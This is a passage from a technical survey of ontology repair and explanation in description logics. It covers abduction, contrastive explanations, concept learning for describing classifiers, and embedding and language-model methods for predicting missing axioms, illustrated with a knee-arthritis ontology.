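A counterexample does not directly show how to repair the ontology. Abduction, or reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation, addresses this. In Koopmann's example, someone sees a wet street and supposes that it has rained, although somebody may have spilled water.

For an ontology, the observation is an axiom, or a set of axioms, that should follow. A hypothesis is a set of axioms that makes the observation follow when added to the ontology, without causing a contradiction. No hypothesis exists if the ontology already contradicts itself, a case that *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) takes up. The variants of abduction differ in what they look for:

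| Variant | Question about the knee ontology | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facts (ABox abduction) | A patient's disease is an arthritis. Why is it not a knee arthritis? | Its site is a particular knee joint. |
| Axioms (TBox abduction) | Why is knee osteoarthritis not a kind of knee arthritis? | M |
| Both (KB abduction) | A patient's disease is an osteoarthritis. Why is it not a knee arthritis? | M, and its site is a particular knee joint. |
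| Concepts (concept abduction) | What must we add to the concept of knee osteoarthritis to place it under knee arthritis? | The concept Arthritis |

Even a single question can have many answers. Each of these four axioms alone would make KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis follow from K1 to K4:

| Label | Hypothesis | True? |
|---|---|---|
| M | Osteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis | Yes |
| N | KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis | Yes |
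| S | KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis | Yes |
| F | ∃site.KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis | No |

F means that everything with a knee joint as its site is an arthritis, which would include a torn ligament. Adding F produces the missing conclusion because K2 gives knee osteoarthritis a knee joint as its site, F then makes it an arthritis, and K3 makes it a knee arthritis. S is the missing conclusion itself, which is always a hypothesis unless a further condition excludes it.

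Koopmann lists criteria that researchers use to narrow the choice of hypotheses. Knowing which hypotheses are stronger helps in applying these criteria. N and S are equivalent given K1 to K4. M and F each imply both N and S, but neither M nor F implies the other.

| Criterion | Hypotheses that meet it |
|---|---|
| It causes no contradiction. | M, N, S, F |
| It does not entail the conclusion by itself. | M, N, F |
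| No other hypothesis has fewer axioms. | M, N, S, F |
| No other hypothesis is weaker. | N, S |
| None of the other three is stronger. | M, F |

M and F meet exactly the same criteria, although one is true and the other is false. Looking beyond these four for the strongest hypothesis gives a worse result, because EL axioms cannot contradict each other, so the strongest hypothesis in EL is that every concept includes every individual.

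Allowing only concept names in hypotheses excludes F but still allows another false axiom, Osteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis. The restriction does make the search fast, because the knee ontology has six concept names and therefore only 30 possible is-a relations between different names. A program can add all 30, then try deleting them one at a time, as when it computes a justification. If the last axiom it tries to delete is sufficient alone, that axiom will be the answer, so the program may return M, S or the false axiom, depending only on the order.

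Koopmann uses two small ontologies to show that the logical form of an explanation does not determine whether it is useful. In the first, a vulnerable machine in contact with a worm is an infected computer, and "it was vulnerable and in contact with a worm" is a good explanation of an infection. In the second, a patient who has the corona virus is a corona patient, but "the person is a patient and has the corona virus" is not a useful explanation of why someone is a corona patient. The two ontologies and their explanations are identical except for the names, so a criterion based only on structure cannot distinguish them.

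### Choosing a vocabulary

One remedy is to let the user choose which names a hypothesis may contain. For example, a user asking why a pizza is not classified as vegetarian might allow the names of its toppings but forbid the category "vegetarian topping". In the knee ontology, forbidding KneeOsteoarthritis and KneeArthritis excludes N and S, and also forbidding site and KneeJoint excludes F. With the three remaining names, every hypothesis that works also entails M. But a user would nearly have to know the answer to choose exactly those names.

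Evee can limit its search for hypotheses to a chosen vocabulary, but the list may still be endless. In one example, a user asks how a patient could have caught Ebola. The patient may have caught it from someone who had contact with an infected bat, or from someone who caught it from such a person, and so on. Evee presents the simplest hypotheses first and produces more on request.

Some missing conclusions can be explained only by very large hypotheses. Koopmann describes ontologies that use disjointness axioms to build a counter. A thing of type B has the number 0, a thing linked to one with the number i has the number i + 1, and a thing with the highest number, 2ⁿ − 1, is of type A. If the vocabulary contains only B and the link, a hypothesis that would make something an A must include the whole chain, which takes at least 2ⁿ facts, even though the ontology grows only polynomially with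 n.

### Matching what is known with what is needed

Connection-minimality, another restriction, favours hypotheses that join the two sides of the missing relation directly. To explain why A ⊑ B is missing, the program looks for a concept C that the ontology places above A and a concept D that it places below B. C and D must have the same structure and differ only in some names. The hypothesis links the names that differ. The knee ontology supplies such a pair:

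- Known about knee osteoarthritis, from K1 and K2: Osteoarthritis ⊓ ∃site.KneeJoint
- Sufficient for knee arthritis, from K3: Arthritis ⊓ ∃site.KneeJoint

The only difference is between Osteoarthritis and Arthritis, so the hypothesis is M.

In Koopmann's example, an ontology fails to entail that professors are researchers. One hypothesis is that every chair is a research position and every PhD is a diploma. Another is that every professor is a poet and all poetry is a research paper. Both contain two axioms and pass the earlier minimality tests, but only the first is connection-minimal. The second depends on the ontology's axioms about poets, which have nothing to do with professors.

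The restriction still allows false axioms. Osteoarthritis and KneeArthritis also match, since both are single names, and they give the false axiom that every osteoarthritis is a knee arthritis. Similarly, matching the degenerative changes in SNOMED CT's old account of osteoarthritis with the inflammatory changes in the definition of arthritis falsely suggests that every degenerative change is inflammatory. SNOMED CT's editors instead added the axiom Osteoarthritis ⊑ ∃morphology.Inflammation. Evee's connection-minimal search could not have proposed this axiom, because its hypotheses never contain roles such as morphology.

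Evee can add any hypothesis to the ontology with one click and then display a proof of the conclusion. If F were added, the proof would be valid but its premise would be false. A medical expert or, in newer systems, a language model must therefore judge the hypotheses.

### Repair with an expert's judgement

Lambrix makes this judgement part of the definition of a repair. A repair problem consists of an ontology, its missing conclusions, its wrong conclusions and an expert who can judge any axiom. A repair is a set of axioms to add and a set to delete. The expert must consider every added axiom true and every deleted axiom false. The repaired ontology must have a model, entail the missing conclusions and no longer entail the wrong ones. This definition excludes F but allows M, N and S.

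Wei-Kleiner, Dragisic and Lambrix argue in *Abduction Framework for Repairing Incomplete EL Ontologies* that ontology repair and diagnosis should prefer different solutions. A diagnostician wants to keep the supposed cause as small as possible, while an ontology editor wants to add as much true information as possible. In their example, a small medical ontology states that endocarditis is a carditis, an inflammation of the heart, but lacks the relation "endocarditis is a pathological phenomenon". Adding "carditis is a cardiovascular disease" supplies the missing relation and also adds information about other kinds of carditis. Adding "carditis is a fracture" would supply it too, and only an expert can reject that.

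Lambrix describes a search method for simple hierarchies that follows this preference. It replaces the left side of a missing relation with more general concepts and the right side with more specific ones. Suppose an audit of the knee ontology finds that KneeOsteoarthritis ⊑ JointDisease is missing. The left side can be KneeOsteoarthritis or Osteoarthritis, and the right side can be JointDisease, Arthritis or KneeArthritis, which gives six candidates. An expert would reject only Osteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis. Of the five that remain, M is the preferred repair because it yields the other four.

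If the audit had reported S instead, the method would not have found M, because S follows from M only through the definition K3, and the method uses only is-a relations between named concepts. The ontology has no concept below KneeArthritis, so the only candidates are S and the false Osteoarthritis ⊑ KneeArthritis. The editor would add S and end up with a shallow explanation.

Finding the most informative repair would require asking the expert about every possible relation, which is impractical for a large ontology. Wei-Kleiner and colleagues therefore judge repairs on two criteria, more information and no redundant axioms, and accept a repair if no other is better on one without being worse on the other. Experts also make mistakes, but Lambrix cites tests of programs that match concepts between two ontologies, in which advice from simulated experts still helped when up to 30% of their answers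 were wrong.

### Why this one and not that one?

People often ask for an explanation because they expected something else. In 1990, the philosopher Peter Lipton argued that an answer to "Why P rather than Q?" should cite a difference between the causes of P and the history of Q. Koopmann's 2025 tutorial still described such contrastive explanations as future work for description logics. Two formal accounts have appeared since.

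*Can You Tell the Difference?* (Koopmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a job interview. A qualified candidate with a journal publication gets an interview, and anyone who leads a group or has funding is qualified. Alice has published in a journal, leads a group and has funding. Bob has published at AAAI, a conference. The ontology entails that Alice gets an interview but not that Bob does.

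Separate explanations of why Alice gets an interview and Bob does not may address different factors. The justification for Alice may cite her group, while the hypothesis for Bob may involve funding. A contrastive explanation applies one pattern to both people and separates what they share from what only Alice has. In this example, both have a publication, but only Alice's is in a journal, and only she has funding.

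The definition also handles contradictions. Suppose only group leaders are qualified, Bob is a postdoc, and postdocs cannot lead groups. The explanation is then that Bob would have needed to lead a group, and it lists the fact that he is a postdoc as a conflict.

*Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a company that hires qualified AI experts. Alice and Bob are both qualified, but Alice publishes in machine learning and Bob in mathematics. The explanation of why the company would hire Alice but not Bob separates what supports Alice's case, what the ontology already records about Bob, and what one would have to assume about Bob. Since both are qualified, the difference is that Bob lacks a publication in machine learning. The paper also covers questions about one person and two concepts, such as why Bob is a theorist rather than an AI expert.

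The two accounts treat the knee ontology differently. Suppose a clinic records that Ben has arthritis in his knee and Ada has osteoarthritis in hers. K3 implies that Ben's disease is a knee arthritis, but without M it does not follow that Ada's is. The November 2025 account can match Ben's knee with Ada's, which gives the explanation that both diseases affect a knee joint but only Ben's is an arthritis.

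The May 2026 account favours explanations in which the statements about the two cases are as similar as possible. Its method takes the justification for Ben's disease and replaces his disease with Ada's, but keeps Ben's knee. The explanation then assumes that Ada's disease is an arthritis and that its site is Ben's knee. The method works well when both people can share the other thing involved, such as a field of research, but not when each has their own, such as a knee.

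### How hard contrasts are to compute

The table gives results for EL, or for EL with disjointness axioms.

| Account | Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Find an explanation whose difference contains no smaller one | Polynomial time |
| November 2025 | Check that no other explanation has fewer facts in its difference | coNP-complete |
| November 2025 | Check that no other explanation has fewer conflicts, if explanations may introduce new individuals | ExpTime-complete |
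| May 2026 | Find the closest match for two individuals | Polynomial time |
| May 2026 | Decide whether an explanation of a given size exists for two concepts | NP-complete |

Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and none exists for ExpTime-complete problems. Avoiding conflicts is hard partly because it can require inventing exponentially many individuals.

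A contrast can also be simpler than the explanations it combines. Mahmood and colleagues construct ontologies in which a fact has exponentially many justifications but the contrast has only one smallest explanation. The justifications differ in their general axioms, which apply equally to both individuals, so the contrast leaves them out.

Both teams tested programs on existing ontologies with automatically generated questions. Koopmann and colleagues report averages of 1.42 facts in the difference for 14 ontologies in EL with disjointness and 1.29 for 67 in a richer logic. The shared part averaged only 0.45 and 0.34 facts, even though the researchers had chosen pairs of individuals with at least one concept in common, so a typical explanation had little to contrast. On average, their programs took about 3 and 9 seconds and answered about 35 of 50 questions per ontology within the ten-minute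 limit for each. Mahmood and colleagues tested 41 ontologies and report an average of one missing fact, a running time of 0.4 seconds and conflicts in 4% of cases. Neither team tested whether people find the explanations helpful.

### When the difference is only in the records

Like a reasoner's negative answer, the word "not" in a contrastive explanation can mean that a statement is false or only that it does not follow from the ontology. Mahmood and colleagues add a third person, Carl, about whom the ontology states only that he publishes in machine learning. They interpret the contrast with Alice as showing "that Alice is qualified whereas Carl is not", but the ontology does not state that Carl is unqualified. Their formal definition is more careful, since it places "Carl is qualified" among the missing facts.

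Both accounts are also limited to missing facts about individuals and take the general axioms as given. In Ada's case, "Only Ben's disease is an arthritis" directs a doctor to the right place, but the suggested addition is that Ada's disease is an arthritis. This would correct Ada's record but leave the next patient with knee osteoarthritis unclassified. The doctor still has to realise that the missing statement is M, which concerns every osteoarthritis.

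### Does abduction assume its own conclusion?

One objection to abduction is that it assumes the missing conclusion is true. Someone who infers rain from a wet street has seen that the street is wet, but a user who asks why an axiom does not follow may be wrong to expect it. If the user asks why KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis is missing, a program can answer that it would follow from KneeJoint ⊑ KneeArthritis, without indicating that a knee joint is not a kind of arthritis.

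The objection is right about any explanation of the form "this does not follow because the ontology lacks H", since that wording implies that the ontology ought to contain H. The definition of a hypothesis guarantees only that "this would follow if H were added", which is correct whether or not the conclusion is true.

Lambrix's definition makes the assumption testable. If all the ontology's axioms are true and the expert makes no mistakes, a false conclusion has no repair, because true axioms cannot entail it. Every hypothesis for KneeJoint ⊑ Arthritis must therefore contain at least one false axiom, which the expert will find on examining it. A hypothesis can thus help expose a mistaken expectation by replacing a doubtful claim with one that is easier to judge.

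The test's result depends on what the expert believes at the time. In 2021, SNOMED CT's editors would have rejected the hypothesis that osteoarthritis involves inflammation, but they accepted it in 2024.

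## Explaining a machine-learning model in an ontology's vocabulary

The explanations so far concern conclusions that a reasoner draws, or fails to draw, from axioms. Many systems that people want explained contain no axioms. A classifier, for example, is a program that learns from past cases to sort new ones into classes, such as loan applications to grant or refuse. If the classifier is a neural network, it decides by a long calculation with numbers that mean nothing to the applicant. Researchers can use an ontology to describe which cases such a model accepts, but the description is limited to what the ontology's vocabulary can express.

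### Linking a model to concepts

Describing a model in an ontology's vocabulary requires links between the model's inputs or internal values and the ontology's concepts. Confalonieri and Guizzardi report that some researchers make these links by hand. Others train a small additional network for each concept to estimate from the model's internal values whether the concept applies. Using an existing general ontology can save the work of building a new one, but people still have to check and adjust the links.

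Once the links exist, a program can vary how much detail it shows. Confalonieri and Guizzardi imagine a model that predicts heart attacks. A doctor reads that the patient has asymptomatic chest pain and a particular slope in the heart's electrical trace, and that the risk is 89%. For a lay reader, the program replaces the two findings with "high blood pressure" and "89%" with "high". It can merge the findings because the example ontology defines high blood pressure as the combination of the two. In reality, blood pressure is measured separately, so the simpler explanation is wrong.

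### Decision trees that prefer general concepts

A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in a classification. Trepan, an older program, extracts one from a neural network. It uses the network to label examples, picks the question that best separates the classes (the one with the highest "information gain"), and repeats this in each branch. When few examples remain in a branch, it generates new ones for the network to label.

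Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, changed the choice of question. Their version, Trepan Reloaded, multiplies each feature's information gain by a weight:

weight = log(number of concepts at or below the feature) / log(number of concepts in the ontology)

General concepts get higher weights. In a small loan ontology with 13 concepts, "entity" has 12 concepts at or below it and a weight of 0.97, while "loan applicant" has two and a weight of 0.27. A feature missing from the ontology has a weight of 0, so it cannot appear in the tree.

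In a study with 63 people, participants used the ontology-based trees faster and more accurately than the ordinary ones, and rated them easier to understand. The ontology-based trees' fidelity, the share of cases on which tree and network agree, was almost as high as that of the ordinary trees. It averaged 92.63% for loans, compared with 92.73% for the ordinary trees, and 88.17% for heart disease, compared with 89.23%.

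However, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education. If the network refuses some applicants because of their credit history, the tree has to describe those refusals using other features. The study would not have detected this, because it tested whether people could use a tree, not whether they learned what the network based its decisions on.

### Learning a concept from examples

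Instead of building a tree, a program can look for a single concept that describes the accepted cases, a task called concept learning. The program receives an ontology, recorded facts about individuals, and sets of positive and negative examples. In *Learning Description Logic Concepts*, Funk, Jung and colleagues (2019) define a solution as a concept C such that the ontology and the facts entail that every positive example belongs to C, and do not entail this for any negative example.

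Suppose a neural network flags some of a clinic's patients for a treatment programme, and the clinic wants to know which patients the network flags. The role "has" links each patient to a condition.

| Patient | Condition in the record | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | Knee osteoarthritis | Yes |
| Ben | Knee arthritis | Yes |
| Cleo | Broken wrist | No |
| Dan | Torn ligament, with a knee joint as its site | No |
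| Eve | Arthritis, with no site recorded | No |

The flagged patients are the positive examples. Zhang, Röder and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Benchmarking through the Lense of Concept Learning*, describe the usual search:

1. Start with ⊤, which covers everyone.
2. Make the concept more specific in many ways, for instance by replacing ⊤ with a concept name or adding a role.
3. Find out which examples each new concept covers, and give the concept a score.
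4. Take the best concept that the program has not yet refined, and repeat until one has a perfect score or time runs out.

A common score is F1, which combines precision and recall. If a concept covers t flagged and f unflagged patients and misses m flagged ones, F1 is 2t / (2t + f + m). The table shows some concepts that the search might reach using K1 to K4, with and without the missing axiom M (Osteoarthritis ⊑ Arthritis).

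| Concept | Covered with M | F1 | Covered without M | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | All five | 0.57 | All five | 0.57 |
| ∃has.∃site.KneeJoint | Ada, Ben, Dan | 0.80 | Ada, Ben, Dan | 0.80 |
| ∃has.Arthritis | Ada, Ben, Eve | 0.80 | Ben, Eve | 0.50 |
| ∃has.KneeArthritis | Ada, Ben | 1.00 | Ben | 0.67 |

With M, the program learns that the network flags patients with knee arthritis. Without M, its best description is "patients with a knee condition", which wrongly includes Dan.

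Such a search has infinitely many concepts to try. Zhang and colleagues narrow it by generating only concepts that cover at least one example and slightly penalizing longer concepts. *SAT-Based Bounded Fitting for the Description Logic ALC* (2025) instead tests whether any concept up to a given size fits the examples, partly because a shorter concept may be a more transparent explanation. *Bounded Fitting for Expressive Description Logics* (2026) reports promising results for this approach in richer logics too.

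### When no concept separates the examples

*Semantics-Aware Caching for Concept Learning* (2026) notes that perfect separation is often impossible in practice. One cause is a missing concept. Suppose the clinic's network also reads X-rays, and it flags Finn but not Gita because Finn's image shows bone spurs. The ontology has no concept for bone spurs, and both records list only knee osteoarthritis. Each patient therefore has a knee osteoarthritis whose site is a knee joint, and nothing in either record distinguishes them.

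A simulation makes this precise for EL. It matches things in one description with things in another so that two conditions hold:

- Whatever concept names apply to a thing also apply to its match.
- If a role links a thing to a second thing, the same role links its match to a match of that second thing.

Matching Finn, Finn's disease and Finn's knee with their counterparts in Gita's record satisfies both conditions, so every EL concept that covers Finn also covers Gita. Neither a richer logic nor more axioms would distinguish the two patients, because their records are identical apart from the individuals' names and any new axiom would apply equally to both. Someone has to add a concept for bone spurs and record that Finn has them.

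When there are several positive examples, Funk and colleagues combine them into a product, which keeps only what they have in common. They work with universal models, in which an EL concept applies to an individual exactly when this follows from the ontology and the facts. They prove that an EL concept separates the positive examples from a negative one exactly when there is no simulation from the product to the negative example. If there are several negative examples, the program can find a separating concept for each and join these concepts with "and".

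M matters because of this condition. Without M, the ontology classifies Ada's disease as an osteoarthritis and a knee osteoarthritis, and Ben's as a knee arthritis, an arthritis and a joint disease. The two diseases share no concept name, so the product contains only "has some condition whose site is a knee joint". Dan's torn ligament matches that, so a simulation exists and no EL concept separates Ada and Ben from Dan. With M, both diseases are classified as knee arthritis and Dan's torn ligament is not, so the simulation fails.

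Funk and colleagues give a similar example with three authors. One has published at IJCAI, an AI conference, another has published in an AI journal, and the third has written a graphic novel. No EL concept separates the first two from the third without axioms stating that anyone who publishes in either place is an AI researcher. A logic with "or" can separate them without those axioms, using "has published at the conference or in the journal". But such a concept may overfit, merely listing the examples and failing to generalise. The corresponding clinical description would be "has knee osteoarthritis or knee arthritis".

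In some logics richer than EL, missing axioms never prevent a concept from separating the examples. Funk and colleagues prove this for ALCI, which adds "not" and "or" to EL and can follow roles backwards. If no ALCI concept separates the examples, adding ALCI axioms will not produce one, so only new facts can help.

Deciding whether a separating concept exists takes exponential time in the worst case for EL, even if the ontology has no axioms. For EL with backward roles the problem is undecidable, so no program can both find a separating concept whenever one exists and always stop. A program's failure to find one therefore does not prove that the vocabulary is too small.

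An explanation may also use only part of the ontology's vocabulary, for example when a patient should see only everyday terms. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2021) study separation under such a restriction in *Separating Data Examples by Description Logic Concepts with Restricted Signatures*. In the clinic, if "arthritis" and "knee arthritis" were banned, "joint disease" and the site of the condition would together still separate the flagged patients, provided the ontology contains M.

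### When facts are missing

A concept learner makes the closed-world assumption and scores a concept only by the individuals that a reasoner can infer belong to it. If nobody has recorded Ben's diagnosis, "has knee arthritis" covers only Ada, and its score falls from 1 to 0.67 even though it still describes the network correctly.

A missing fact can also make a description look better than it is. Suppose Dan has knee arthritis as well as a torn ligament, but the record omits the arthritis. Because the network did not flag Dan, "has knee arthritis" should score 0.80, but the program gives it 1.

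Kamdem Teyou, Friedrichs and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Reasoning for Robust Instance Retrieval in SHOIQ*, try to fill in such facts while the program retrieves instances. In their example, a knowledge base lists Bob, Paul and Ani as persons and records that Ani knows Joe, but not that Joe is a person. A reasoner cannot infer it. Their program, EBR, works as follows:

1. It turns facts and is-a relations into three-part statements, such as "Ani – knows – Joe".
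2. It trains a model that represents every thing and every role as a list of numbers, and computes a score between 0 and 1 for any statement.
3. It accepts all statements whose score reaches a threshold, whether or not the knowledge base contains them.
4. It combines the results. The instances of "A and B" are those it accepts for both, and the instances of "not A" are all the things it does not accept for A.

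The researchers tested EBR on six data sets, with topics from chemistry to family relationships. On complete data, its answers matched those of ordinary reasoners almost perfectly. The researchers then deleted random axioms and compared the programs' answers with those from the full data. All the programs became less accurate as more axioms were deleted, but EBR did as well as the others or better in most cases, especially when many were missing.

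The paper concludes that EBR can still recover the full set of individuals when facts are missing, but this is stronger than its results support, because EBR's accuracy fell too. The researchers also did not track whether the deleted axioms affected the queries, so some tests may not have measured the effect of missing information.

The study tested concept learning on contradictory data, so it does not show that EBR improves learning from incomplete data. With 10% contradictory statements in a data set about cancer-causing chemicals, four concept learners reached an F1 of 1.00 with EBR, compared with 0.93 to 0.99 with the best alternative. On a historical data set, F1 was higher with EBR for two learners (0.55 against 0.49) and lower for the other two (0.36 against 0.49).

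The gaps left by random deletion also differ from those that editors leave. EBR can predict that Ben has knee arthritis if similar patients have it, but it cannot assign bone spurs to Finn, because that concept is missing from the ontology and so has no list of numbers to represent it.

### Ontologies filled by classifiers

Some researchers connect classifiers to an ontology directly. Papi, in *Semantic Explanations and Reasoning for Machine Learning Models*, writes rules that translate a model's inputs into concepts. For example, a rule might classify anyone whose values for two features add up to at most 3 as a student. An explanation of a decision is then a query in the ontology's terms that covers the case and no case from another class. In the restricted setting Papi analysed, checking an explanation is coNP-complete. Papi's definition allows no exceptions, so the network's decision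 about Finn would have no explanation until the ontology could express bone spurs.

*Formal Reasoning with Learned Predicates* (Cima, Console and Papi, July 2026) describes hybrid knowledge bases, in which a classifier decides membership in each concept and role. In the paper's example, three classifiers determine whether a patient is diabetic, male or pregnant, and an axiom states that no pregnant patient is male. If the classifiers label an input as both male and pregnant, the system discards it, treating it as a combination that no real person has. The system discards as little as possible, and if there are several ways to do this, it returns only the answers that hold under all of them.

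A user can then query several classifiers together in the ontology's terms, for instance to find diabetic patients who are pregnant. Answering these queries can take a great deal of computation, although the problem drops to NP-complete if the axioms mention only concepts and not roles.

This method assumes that the classifiers make no mistakes. If one of them mislabels a real patient and the labels then contradict each other, that patient disappears from the answers. A mislabelling that breaks no axiom goes unnoticed, so a missing disjointness axiom can hide errors here too. A classifier may also not have learned what its concept's name means.

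In another approach, the model writes the ontology itself. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, a 2026 paper on models that process images and text, asks a model to classify an image and justify the answer in description logic. The model states general conditions for each class, lists the features it observes, and shows how they lead to the class. It can introduce any feature it needs, so a fixed vocabulary does not restrict it. But even if the derivation is valid, the model may not have used the axioms it wrote to classify the image.

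### Familiar but wrong descriptions

An ontology may lack the vocabulary to describe a model's behaviour, or it can supply a familiar description that does not fit. The loan decision tree in Trepan Reloaded begins with a question about gender, partly because "gender" is more general in the ontology than "married" or "self-employed". A reader could conclude that the network considers gender first, but the order of the questions reflects the ontology's structure as well as the network's behaviour.

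Fidelity and F1 measure how well a description matches the model's own decisions, so a description that sounds plausible but fits badly gets a low score. This is a useful safeguard, but the experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that the scores must be used carefully.

One study used concept learning to describe when question-answering systems succeed. The positive examples were questions that a system had answered well, and the rest were negative. A learned concept might be "questions whose answer is a place". Over seven combinations of system and question set, the F1 scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.96, and the study's program beat earlier ones, which mostly ran out of time. But the lowest score was only slightly above the 0.27 that ⊤, the concept that covers everything, gets on the same questions. The highest-scoring concept used 107 names and logical signs to describe success on 26 of 116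 questions. A concept that long is hard to read and may be overfitted, which only a test on new questions would show.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 41 people to predict, from a description, whether a system would answer each of 20 questions. The majority was right on 16. The researchers had picked only questions that the description classified correctly, so this result reflects how well people understood the descriptions, not how well the descriptions fit the systems.

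ChatGPT introduced some of the errors when it translated the concepts into English. It turned "not an agent" into "not a person or entity with intent", using everyday knowledge that the ontology did not contain. A formula can therefore fit a model while its English wording misleads the reader, and F1 measures only the fit.

A good score shows that a description and a model agree on the tested cases, but they may still rely on different features. If most of the clinic's patients with knee conditions had arthritis, the description "patients with a knee condition" would fit the network almost perfectly. Testing on more patients like Dan would reveal the difference. For the loan network, one could change only an applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes.

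A poor score may mean that the ontology lacks an axiom, a concept or a fact, or that the search stopped too early. The score alone does not show which. For a small EL ontology, the simulation test can rule out the possibility that the search stopped too early, because it determines whether there was any concept to find.

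## Predicting missing axioms and concepts with learned models

K1 to K4 leave both M and the absurd statement "every knee joint is a case of arthritis" undetermined. A learned model can still rank one above the other because it uses evidence outside logic, such as patterns among existing axioms or the meanings of concept names. Completion is the search for what an ontology lacks. An axiom that a model proposes remains a predicted axiom until an expert confirms it.

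### Concepts as balls

An embedding represents a concept by numbers, such as a position in space. Kulmanov, Liu-Wei and colleagues (2019), in *EL Embeddings*, give each concept a ball in a space with many dimensions. The points inside the ball stand for the concept's instances, so A ⊑ B means that ball A lies inside ball B. If the radii are r_A and r_B, the condition is:

distance between the centres + r_A ≤ r_B

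In two dimensions the balls are circles. Let A have centre (0, 0) and radius 1, B have centre (1, 0) and radius 3, and C have centre (3, 0) and radius 2. The centres of A and B are 1 apart. Adding A's radius gives 2, which is less than B's radius of 3, so A lies inside B. The centres of A and C are 3 apart. Adding A's radius gives 4, which is more than C's radius of 2, so A does not lie inside C.

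The program starts with balls in random positions, then moves and resizes them to reduce a penalty called the loss. For an is-a relation, the loss is essentially the amount by which the condition fails, so it is 0 for A ⊑ B and 2 for A ⊑ C. The loss can also score a candidate axiom that the ontology lacks, and a low loss indicates that the axiom is plausible.

A role is an arrow that shifts every point by the same amount. To satisfy K2, the arrow for site must shift the ball for KneeOsteoarthritis to a position inside the ball for KneeJoint. But an arrow takes each point to only one point, so every disease gets exactly one site. If an ontology states that a disease affects both a knee joint and a hip joint, and that no joint is both, no arrangement of balls can satisfy these axioms unless the disease has no instances. According to *DELE* (2024), the later method Box²EL avoids this limit by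 giving each role two boxes, one for each end of the relation.

"And" is also difficult to represent, because the overlap of two balls is generally not a ball. Read from right to left, K3 requires this overlap to lie inside a third ball. Kulmanov and colleagues worked out the smallest ball around the overlap but found it hard to train with. They instead used an approximation, which requires the third ball to have its centre inside both of the others and to be at least as large as the smaller one. These conditions do not guarantee that the third ball contains the overlap. For example, if the first two balls are identical and the third has the same size but a slightly different centre, the conditions are met but part of the overlap lies outside the third ball.

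Kulmanov and colleagues also argue that if the total loss reaches zero, the balls form a model of the ontology, but their published formulas do not support this. For an axiom of the form ∃r.C ⊑ D, which K3 needs, the loss falls to zero as soon as two balls overlap, although the axiom requires one to lie inside the other. Mashkova and Hoehndorf note that the released program differs from the published formulas for two kinds of axiom.

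### Boxes, and what the structure leaves open

The overlap of two boxes with parallel sides is always a box, so boxes can represent "and" exactly. The following two-dimensional boxes satisfy K3:

| Concept | Left to right | Bottom to top |
|---|---|---|
| Arthritis | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Things with a knee joint as their site | 2 to 6 | 1 to 5 |
| KneeArthritis (the overlap) | 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 |

If Osteoarthritis now spans 1 to 3 on the first axis and 0 to 2 on the second, it lies inside Arthritis and M holds. K1 and K2 require KneeOsteoarthritis to lie inside both Osteoarthritis and the box for things with a knee joint as their site. KneeOsteoarthritis can therefore extend at most from 2 to 3 on the first axis and from 1 to 2 on the second, which is inside KneeArthritis, so the geometry reproduces the three-step proof from M.

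But Osteoarthritis could equally run from 5 to 7 and from 0 to 2, outside Arthritis. KneeOsteoarthritis would then fit between 5 and 6 and between 1 and 2, and K1 to K4 would all still hold, as long as the box for JointDisease covers Arthritis. Both arrangements have zero loss, so these four axioms do not favour M. A larger ontology may contain axioms that favour one arrangement, but Li, Bailleux and colleagues (2024) observe in *CONTOR* that methods relying on structure alone need very large ontologies with enough regularity.

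Training usually includes false examples too. Kulmanov and colleagues create them by replacing one concept in an axiom like K2 with a random one, and they exclude only axioms already in the ontology. The program can therefore be trained to reject a true axiom that nobody has written down. *EL Embeddings* tested the method on predicting which proteins interact, rather than on filling gaps in a hierarchy, and it did better than earlier measures of similarity.

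### Judging an axiom by its wording

The methods above ignore the names of concepts, although anyone who knows the words "osteoarthritis" and "arthritis" would guess M. Text-based methods use this knowledge by treating an axiom as a question about language: does the first phrase imply the second? Researchers call such questions natural language inference. BERTSubs, a program by Chen and colleagues, works in three steps:

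1. It turns each side of the axiom into a phrase. Wine ⊓ ∃hasColor.Red, for example, becomes "wine that has color red".
2. It gives both phrases to a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text.
3. A classifier on top of the language model decides whether the axiom is valid. The program learns to do this from the ontology's own axioms and from altered versions of them.

A chatbot can do the same job if a prompt asks it to answer "true" or "false" to "osteoarthritis implies arthritis".

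This approach depends on concept names having their ordinary meaning. In an Olympics ontology, where "Rings" is a gymnastics event, two language models in the study by Li and colleagues rejected the correct axiom "Rings implies Artistic Gymnastics".

### Carrying a rule over from similar concepts

Another method does not need to know what a rule's conclusion means. Suppose an ontology contains three axioms of the same form:

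- Biologist ⊓ ∃livesIn.UK ⊑ UKScientist
- Geologist ⊓ ∃livesIn.UK ⊑ UKScientist
- Chemist ⊓ ∃livesIn.UK ⊑ UKScientist

Replacing the profession with a blank gives the template X ⊓ ∃livesIn.UK ⊑ UKScientist. If physicists resemble biologists, geologists and chemists, the rule probably holds for physicists too. The program needs only evidence that the four professions are similar, which it can get from how people use the words in text.

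Li and colleagues start from an embedding of each concept name and use a neural network to adjust it based on the other concepts in the same axioms. For a concept with embedding x, the probability that a template holds is σ(x · a + b). The program learns a and b for each template, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A candidate's probability is the highest among the templates it fits, or 0 if it fits none.

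If the knee ontology also placed rheumatoid arthritis and gout under arthritis, the template X ⊑ Arthritis would exist, and the similarity of osteoarthritis to the other two diseases would suggest M. Templates with two blanks could in principle generalize further, for instance from British biologists to French ones, but they performed far worse in practice than templates with one blank.

### How the two approaches compared in 2024

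In earlier tests, programs had to tell real axioms from random alterations, such as "every biologist is a UK". Alterations like this are easy to reject, and others happen to be true. Li and colleagues made the task harder. They held back some of the axioms of seven ontologies, on subjects from wine to genes, and replaced one concept in each axiom with a similar one. Two people checked every altered axiom, and a third decided when they disagreed.

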